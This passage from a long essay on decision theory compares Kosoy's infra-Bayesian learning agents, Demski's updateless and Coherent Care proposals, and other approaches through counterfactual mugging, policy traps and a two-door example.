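The first is that decision theorists usually give the agent a model of its situation and ask only how it should choose. Their theories also call for different kinds of model. Evidential decision theory needs probabilities, causal decision theory needs a network of physical causes, and functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless kind, needs a network that includes logical connections. Kosoy complains that hardly anybody asks whether an agent could learn a model of the required kind. To find out, one has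 to let the agent collect evidence, and repeating the problem is the simplest way to do that. (Kosoy also suspects that people would find it harder to defend taking both boxes if they played every day and watched others go home with the million.)

Repeated games between several agents are also harder than they look. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if each copies the other's last move, but always betraying each other is also stable. Infra-Bayesian agents easily achieve the payoff each could guarantee against a hostile opponent, because this only requires learning the rules of the game.

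Kosoy has since announced a stronger result, called "infra-Bayesian haggling", in which the agents reach outcomes that are nearly *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no agent could do noticeably better without another doing worse. Kosoy had not written out the full proof at the time, and described some of the assumptions about the learning algorithm as plausible but not yet fully understood.

Kosoy applies such results to a single encounter by relying on Demski's idea that all games are repeated games in *logical time*, which measures progress in reasoning. An agent that will act only once can think about its decision with a little computing power, then with more, using what it learned at each stage in the next one. In a metacognitive agent, the computing power available for metalearning serves as logical time, so a long period of thought before one action can contain many rounds of learning.

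Rounds of thought can't fully replace rounds of experience. By thinking longer, an agent can work out that a policy of paying Omega is worth $45 under its prior, but not whether Omega is honest. If the prior is wrong about Omega's honesty, simulating the encounter more times won't correct the error.

### Formal Computational Realism

Formal Computational Realism is the most complete statement of Kosoy's position. It developed from the theory that Kosoy and Appel presented in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In that earlier theory, hypotheses cover both the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the physical world is running.

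An agent can use this to find itself in the universe by asking where its own program is running, so it doesn't need to treat its own point of view as special. The original theory allowed only preferences under which running an extra program never makes things worse, so an agent couldn't object to a program that simulated suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove this restriction.

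Kosoy describes an agent with three parts. The Simulator runs programs, the Learner decides which programs to run, and the Controller deals with the outside world. During training, the Learner experiments on the Simulator and receives no observations from outside. It then writes a program for the Controller, which follows that program from then on.

The Controller still reacts to what it observes, but the Learner has already decided how it will react, using the original prior about physics. The Controller's program is thus a policy in the same sense as in UDT 1.1, though the Learner looks for a good policy by experiment instead of comparing all policies as UDT 1.1 does.

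The *no-regret criterion* defines what it means for the Learner to succeed. Let Θ be a hypothesis about mathematics, and let μ be the Learner's method, which may depend on how long the training lasts. If training lasts for τ steps, L(μ, τ) is the expected loss in the worst case that Θ allows, calculated with the unrevised prior about physics. Leaving out Kosoy's adjustments for randomisation and for the chance that the agent doesn't exist, the criterion is

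Σ L(μ, τ) ≤ Σ [min over π of L(π, τ) + ε(Θ, N)],

where both sums run over all training lengths τ below N, π is any other method that the Learner could have used at that length, and ε(Θ, N) goes to zero as N grows. On average over training lengths, the agent must do almost as well as if it had used the best method for each one.

Each training length counts as one round in logical time. The comparison changes what the Learner does in one round and leaves earlier rounds unchanged, so it ignores any effect on later rounds. Kosoy chose this short-sighted comparison to avoid dealing with irreversible traps in logical time as well.

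### Digits of π and ordinary coins

The criterion treats Demski's weekly mugging differently depending on what Omega uses as a coin. Suppose Omega uses the same unfavourable digit of π in every round of logical time. The true hypothesis about that digit is simple, and an agent that kept paying would lose $100 a round compared with what it could have done under that hypothesis. Its regret would never fade, so the criterion requires it to stop paying.

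If Omega uses a new digit in each round, and the digits are too hard for the agent to calculate in time, the best simple hypothesis is that they behave like tosses of a fair coin. Paying is the better policy under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. Kosoy says the agent would also pay if Omega changed digits only every so many rounds, and suggests this arguably resolves the conflict Demski found between being updateless and learning.

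With an ordinary coin, however, the agent has to keep paying, because the result of a toss is a physical fact and the agent never revises its prior about physics. If that prior gives heads a probability of one half, a Controller that sees tails will pay $100 every week forever, because paying was the best policy when the Learner wrote the program. Readers who thought Demski's agent was foolish will think this one is too.

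Kosoy also believes that the no-regret criterion implies something like Demski's principle of Eventual Learning, but has left the proof for future work. Demski's principle applies to everything the agent observes, including coin flips, whereas the criterion seems to imply at most a version for mathematical facts.

The prior about physics could also still contain policy traps. Kosoy notes that the physicalist theory has a weaker fairness requirement than pseudocausality, so it can handle more kinds of predictor. But pseudocausality freed the man from his tie. Without it, the prior could include a world that runs the agent's program on imaginary evidence and rewards the agent for obeying throughout. The agent would then need a prior about physics that gave such worlds very little weight.

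### When thinking has side effects

The criterion leaves out the side effects of the Learner's own calculations. Kosoy admits that this omission and the allowance for randomisation both depart from strict updatelessness. The defence is that in a fair problem, an agent's results depend only on what it decides. This principle is much like Policy Fairness, which the tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes.

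Some predictors respond to how an agent thinks. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is weak, and fills box A only if a quick analysis confirms that the agent will take one box. An agent that performs long calculations before choosing may be too complicated for the predictor to analyse, in which case it finds the box empty. Kosoy expects a metacognitive agent that faces this problem repeatedly to learn not to use its computer, which makes it easier to predict. This works only if the part of the agent that learns is simple enough for the predictor to analyse. Kosoy thinks some limit like this is unavoidable, because a being that can't analyse even a simple agent hardly counts as a predictor.

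The method relies on repetition, so it doesn't help an agent whose first long calculation causes permanent harm. Kosoy assumes that most programs are safe to run. This is plausible for an agent working alone on an isolated computer, but less plausible if others can observe its reasoning.

### Agents that read each other's code

The largest gap that Kosoy acknowledges concerns agents that meet once and can read each other's programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such agents could each cooperate on condition that the other's program shows it will too. To do this, each has to understand what the other's program will do.

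Kosoy wants the agent to learn what programs mean from experience, rather than have that understanding built in. The agent would meet many different agents over time and see how their code relates to their behaviour. But it meets each of them only once, so it has to apply what it learned from earlier agents to a program it has never seen.

Haggling doesn't solve this problem. Kosoy describes it as closer to trial and error than to understanding another mind, since the agents keep trying things until something works, which isn't possible if they meet only once. Extra thinking time may not be enough either, because the agents may end up simulating each other, and neither simulation need ever finish. Kosoy believes a solution exists but has "only vague ideas" about what it would look like. Until someone finds one, the theory offers no general guidance for the two drivers in Soto's game of chicken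 if they can read each other's policies and will race only once.

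## Where the views part and what would decide between them

The four views differ on how to score an agent, how it could come to understand a problem it meets only once, and how strongly one course of events can depend on what the agent would do in another. They seldom differ on what a given agent would do in a given example.

### How to score an agent

An agent could be scored by its expected utility under its own prior, the utility it gets in the actual world, or its largest regret over all the worlds it might live in. Defenders of a good prior rely on expected utility, Soto cares about results in the situations agents actually face, and learning theorists care about regret.

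Expected utility under the agent's own prior is a weak standard unless we limit which priors are acceptable. Leike and Hutter proved that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is uniquely best under some prior that gives weight to every computable environment. They also constructed a prior of this kind under which all policies are equally good. An odd prior does much less harm to an agent that only makes predictions, because if a program generates the sequence being predicted, switching to another such prior changes the bound on the agent's errors only by a constant.

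The standard would be more attractive if all the worlds in the prior existed, because paying Omega would then take $10 from one real agent and give $100 to another. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski suspects that people who call their priors subjective sometimes slip into assuming this without defending it. Anyone who thinks that only one world is real needs a different reason to care about the average across the worlds in the prior.

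In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski scores agents by their average result under the problem's own probabilities. This requires a new definition of a decision problem. Many philosophers would define a decision problem as a set of beliefs and preferences together with the available actions, which Demski calls a *decision-point*. On that definition, updateful and updateless theories may answer different questions, one about the best action and the other about the best policy. The philosopher Will MacAskill has similarly suggested that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

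Demski wants to compare the theories directly, so he defines a *decision procedure* as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. A *decision problem* is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The problem can call the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but it can't read the procedure's code. Counterfactual mugging tosses a coin and calls the procedure on "the coin landed tails", whichever way the coin really landed. A procedure that pays averages $45, compared with $0 for one that refuses.

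The definition also shows when a problem misinforms the agent. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic defect causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to everybody. An agent that knows it follows this theory therefore learns nothing about its genes from its decision to smoke, and the statistics about other people don't apply to it. If the agent is told that they do, Demski thinks it is unfair to criticise its choice.

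He calls a problem *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if it gives the procedure accurate beliefs. Let P be the distribution over worlds that results from running the procedure in the problem. Each call to the procedure comes with an observation o and beliefs, which must equal P(· | o) unless P(o) is zero. This exception allows Omega to ask what an agent would do on seeing a full box, even if that agent never sees one.

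A stricter condition, *subjective-state calibration*, counts Omega's hypothetical questions as occasions on which the agent really has those beliefs. An agent that seems to see tails must then allow that it may exist only in Omega's imagination. In the mugging, the procedure is called once in Omega's imagination if the coin lands heads and once in reality if it lands tails, so the agent should consider the two equally likely. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so even an updateful agent pays. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine the two conditions turning out to be equally general.

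For any observation-calibrated problem, UDT defines a procedure with the highest possible average. But Demski admits that it doesn't define one procedure that is best for all such problems, because the problem doesn't supply a prior. Suppose one mugging uses a fair coin, and another uses a coin that lands heads only one time in twenty. Paying gains an average of $45 in the first and loses an average of $4.50 in the second (0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10). An agent that has updated on tails is certain of tails in both. Unless its beliefs include a record of the earlier odds, it faces the same decision-point in both muggings, so any single procedure gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

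Demski considers the need for a separate prior a real drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs, although they are optimal for fewer problems. He mentions that including a prior in each decision-point, alongside the current beliefs, could reduce this drawback. The prior could then differ between decision-points, which would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.

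The obedient agent suffers this loss in full. After the evidence has refuted the trap, it still acts on a prior that doesn't fit the problem, even though its current beliefs may be perfectly calibrated. The optimality result applies only to an agent whose prior fits the problem.

The philosopher David Lewis rejected a similar requirement because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Demski answers that nobody puts flaws into a design on purpose. This is a good reply about self-knowledge, Lewis's main concern, but it works less well for a broad prior, which a designer can't leave out because the agent needs it to learn.

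Demski doesn't think calibration is realistic either. He assumes it in place of a theorem showing that the agent would learn its situation, and he would drop the assumption only if he had such a theorem. With irreversible traps, there may be no such theorem. An agent calibrated for just one of the two-button environments already knows which button is safe, but it could not have learned this by pressing them.

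Progress in learning theory could make the choice of score less important. In a learnable class of environments, the best policies under a suitable prior also have vanishing regret in every member, so the different scores favour the same agents. Finding a rich prior that lets ordinary UDT learn and still do well in counterfactual muggings would largely vindicate those who think a good prior is enough. If someone proved that no such prior exists, they would have to explain why expected utility matters more than results.

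Part of the disagreement may be about what agents care about, which no theorem can settle. *Coherent Care* starts from the observation that the parts of an agent normally serve common purposes, as a shark's skin and heart do. Demski suggests grouping possible worlds by what the agent might turn out to value, and rejecting any policy that could be improved for some groups without harming others. With a single group, this gives ordinary UDT. If worlds that differ in any fact belong to different groups, it allows fully updateful behaviour. An agent that cares only about the real world could then refuse to pay Omega, because its uncertainty about the coin toss would be part of its uncertainty about what it values. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out.

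### Understanding a problem that comes only once

In an online discussion, Demski debated with a reader who asked why anybody should pay Omega in a single mugging that the agent had never considered in advance. The reader didn't want an answer that turned this into a repeated mugging.

Demski replied that we first have to explain how the agent came to believe it was facing Omega. An agent with no history before its only decision would have learned nothing, so no choice it made, including refusing, could count as unreasonable.

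The reader objected that an agent can learn about a situation without having been in it, by watching other agents face Omega or hearing about Omega from someone who has proved trustworthy. Demski agreed, and had already said that an agent could become confident it was in a counterfactual mugging without having met one before. But he expected a learning agent to handle the new case by generalising from similar ones, which he thought would work much like repetition. Even an agent that spends all its time thinking about one problem gets better by practising on related problems. This is what Demski meant when he described all games as repeated games in logical time. The reader was happy to study repeated problems first, but saw no reason to treat this one as repeated.

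The reader is right that an agent's knowledge needn't come from its own attempts, and with irreversible traps it often can't. Many walkers, for example, have learned to avoid deadly mushrooms because someone else died from eating one. Demski's point still matters, because the walker has to recognise that the mushroom they find is the same kind.

Testimony helps an updateless agent much less in a policy trap. The man with the tie ignored the lawyer's evidence, and he would have kept wearing the tie even if a hundred other people had taken theirs off without harm.

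Demski thought an agent might reasonably refuse a few muggings before it settled on paying, as long as it didn't refuse forever. From the outside, this would look like making a finite number of mistakes and then learning. That standard is sensible when each mistake loses a small payment, but poor for an agent that gets a single run and may lose everything through one mistake. The reader also imagined higher stakes, with Omega wanting the agent's hand in return for saving its life had the coin landed the other way. Demski still thought this was a good deal.

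They also disagreed about whether the usual argument for paying, that agents who pay do better on average, is circular. The reader pointed out that the average includes worlds the agent knows it isn't in, and that whether those worlds should count is the question at issue. Demski answered that people who discuss decision theory are thinking ahead to guide their later choices, when both results of the toss are still possible, so they should consider the average. The reader thought this assumed its conclusion, because one can just as easily imagine being in the mugging already.

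Demski's answer gives good reason to adopt a policy of paying in future muggings. It doesn't show that an agent who has no such policy and has already seen the coin land tails is wrong to refuse. Showing that requires a reason the agent can accept while knowing how the coin landed.

The reader thought the *Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* supplied one. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* credits Chris Leong and another contributor, cousin_it, with inventing it independently. The dilemma combines two mirror-image muggings on a single coin flip, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. An agent that would pay on both sides gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Updating therefore leaves the agent worse off even in the world it knows it is in.

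This argument doesn't require repetition or an average over worlds, but its conclusion is narrower. In the ordinary mugging, an agent that pays on tails gets nothing back in that world, so someone could consistently accept the symmetrical offer and refuse the ordinary one. A Geometric UDT agent does this when it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. An agent also has to know what Omega would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and it can't check that by looking at its own world.

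A theorem about generalisation would help to settle how much repetition matters. It would have to show that an agent that has watched others face a problem, or has faced similar problems itself, does nearly as well in its only encounter as an agent with direct experience. Plaut and colleagues have proved something close to this for irreversible traps, assuming that a mentor's advice stays nearly right in similar situations. Kosoy left open the corresponding problem for predictors, which concerns agents that meet once and can read each other's code.

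### Whether the world limits cross-branch effects

An agent could avoid policy traps by assuming that what happens in one branch depends only weakly on what it would do in others. Demski's imaginary critic calls this assumption delusional unless reality works that way.

It isn't obvious what facts about reality would decide between the views. In a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski notes that links between branches are always subjective. An agent that sees tails believes that Omega's simulation would have matched what the agent really does. The agent can gather evidence about how well Omega predicts people, but it can't observe the heads branch.

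Diffractor's account of Kosoy's update rule, in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, makes it easier to see what the assumption limits. After a history h, an agent that follows the rule keeps track of three things. One is the probability λ of reaching h, and another is the environment from h onwards. The last is a number b, the part of its expected utility that comes from courses of events in which h never happens. It then evaluates its options by

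λ × (expected utility from here on) + b.

Suppose the agent sees tails in the original mugging, so λ is 1/2. If Omega predicts that it would pay, b is 0.5 × $100 = $50, and paying brings the total to $45. If Omega predicts that it would refuse, b is zero, and refusing keeps the total at zero. The agent would have compared the same amounts before the toss, so it can update on tails and still choose to pay. An ordinary updateful agent loses the $45 because it discards b.

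The same description fits the obedience example. For the updateless agent, λ is 10⁻⁶. Disobeying gains it 0.8 in the true world, an expected gain of 8 × 10⁻⁷, but also reduces b by 10⁻⁵, the value of the trap's reward. A restriction on cross-branch effects can free the agent only if it stops the agent's current action from changing b so much.

UDT1.01 relies on the agent believing that such effects are uncommon, but the agent wouldn't have to trace each one. For example, it might notice that people who never reveal secrets tend to do well, without knowing which situations produce the benefit. It would then need to store only how its behaviour in each situation affects its expected utility, rather than how each situation affects every other. For a run of ten steps with two actions and two observations, that reduces the description from about a million numbers to a few thousand.

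This suggests that an agent could learn from experience how much its dispositions matter. But everyday cases may be a poor guide to rare, high-stakes ones, and an agent with one run may meet only one high-stakes case. It would also have to distinguish between kinds of predictor. Diffractor mentions opponents who can see a commitment the agent makes now but aren't clever enough to predict what it would decide later. Many people are like this. Against them, an early public promise has much more influence than a private disposition to act the same way, so an agent that assumed every influence was weak would make too few promises.

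If Demski is right that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such links, the charge of delusion is much weaker, since the restriction would follow from what the agent is able to believe. But policy traps are a difficulty for this claim. The short sentence "The agent gets a reward if it would always obey" links the reward to every situation the agent could be in, and a limited agent can believe it without listing those situations. A proof of Demski's claim would have to show why such general beliefs don't count, or why a limited agent wouldn't act on them.

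A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that theory could answer such questions. The commenter argued that every design involves tradeoffs, and expected to learn more from trial and error about which agents suit our environment. Demski replied that theorists can keep making their assumptions more realistic, and that the main results often survive. For instance, most of the practical predictions of Newton's theory of gravity still hold in general relativity.

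Observing how employers, rivals and lenders respond to people's dispositions could show whether Diffractor's class is a good approximation for ordinary predictors. But policy traps depend on worlds that nobody has observed, and such observations could not establish how much weight to give those worlds.

### Obedience and the two doors

The proposals clearly differ in the obedience example. The prior score in the table is the expected utility of each agent's policy under the original prior, which gives the trap ten times the weight of the true world.

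| Agent | What it does after the evidence refutes the trap | Prior score | Utility in the true world |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 with the original prior | Obeys | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| UDT 1.1 with the trap excluded from its prior | Disobeys | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Eventual Learning with a short lag | Soon disobeys | Nearly 10⁻⁶ | Nearly 1 |
| Geometric UDT | Disobeys | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian agent with the trap as a separate hypothesis | Disobeys | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

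Revising or restricting the prior therefore lowers the agent's prior score by about nine tenths and multiplies its actual utility by five. Not every kind of revision has this effect. For example, an agent that follows the proposal of Macé and colleagues normally keeps obeying. With Eventual Learning, the result depends on the length of the lag. If rewards accumulate evenly over 1,000 days and the agent obeys for the first 100, it gets 0.92. If the lag is longer than the run, it gets 0.2.

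Always obeying has a slightly lower worst-case regret than always disobeying. Obeying has a regret of 0.8 in the true world and none under the trap, while disobeying has a regret of 1 under the trap. A learning theorist who wanted the agent to disobey would have to exclude the trap from the class of environments, which is another way of restricting the prior.

The last column of the table is slightly unfair to the updateless agent, because it assumes the trap is false. Had the trap been real, the obedient agent would have got 1 and the others 0, and the prior gave this case ten times the probability of the true world. If those odds were as well founded as a fair coin's, one could defend obeying in the same way as paying Omega.

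But if the prior favours short programs, a tenfold difference is only about three bits, and choosing a different programming language can change program lengths by more than that. An agent that gives up 0.8 on this basis is relying on an arbitrary feature of its prior, even after the evidence has shown that the trap is false. In such a case, the agents that disobey have the better policy.

Irreversible traps give a different result. Suppose one of two doors leads to safety, worth 1, and the other to ruin, worth 0. The agent assigns a prior probability of 70% to the left door being safe, and it must choose before it can learn more.

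UDT 1.1 and an updateful agent both take the left door. Restricting cross-branch effects makes no difference, because the outcome depends only on the door the agent actually takes. An agent that follows Eventual Learning has no observations to take into account. Geometric UDT's updateful fallback is to take the left door, and any change would make the agent worse off if that door is safe. Kosoy's metacognitive agent learns nothing new from its simulations. All these agents have a 30% chance of ruin.

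Some other methods do worse because they compromise between hypotheses, which doesn't help when the agent can go through only one door. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret is to toss a coin, which raises the chance of ruin to 50%. Demski's earlier bargaining sketch, in which each side gets nothing if they don't agree, also gives a coin toss. If each side's bargaining power depends on its prior probability, the agent takes the left door 70% of the time, and its chance of ruin is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

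Information would help all of them, as the coloured light did with the two buttons. Following an adviser who is right 90% of the time would cut the chance of ruin to 10%. A safe alternative to both doors would also help, but an agent that maximises expected utility would take it only if it was worth more than 0.7.
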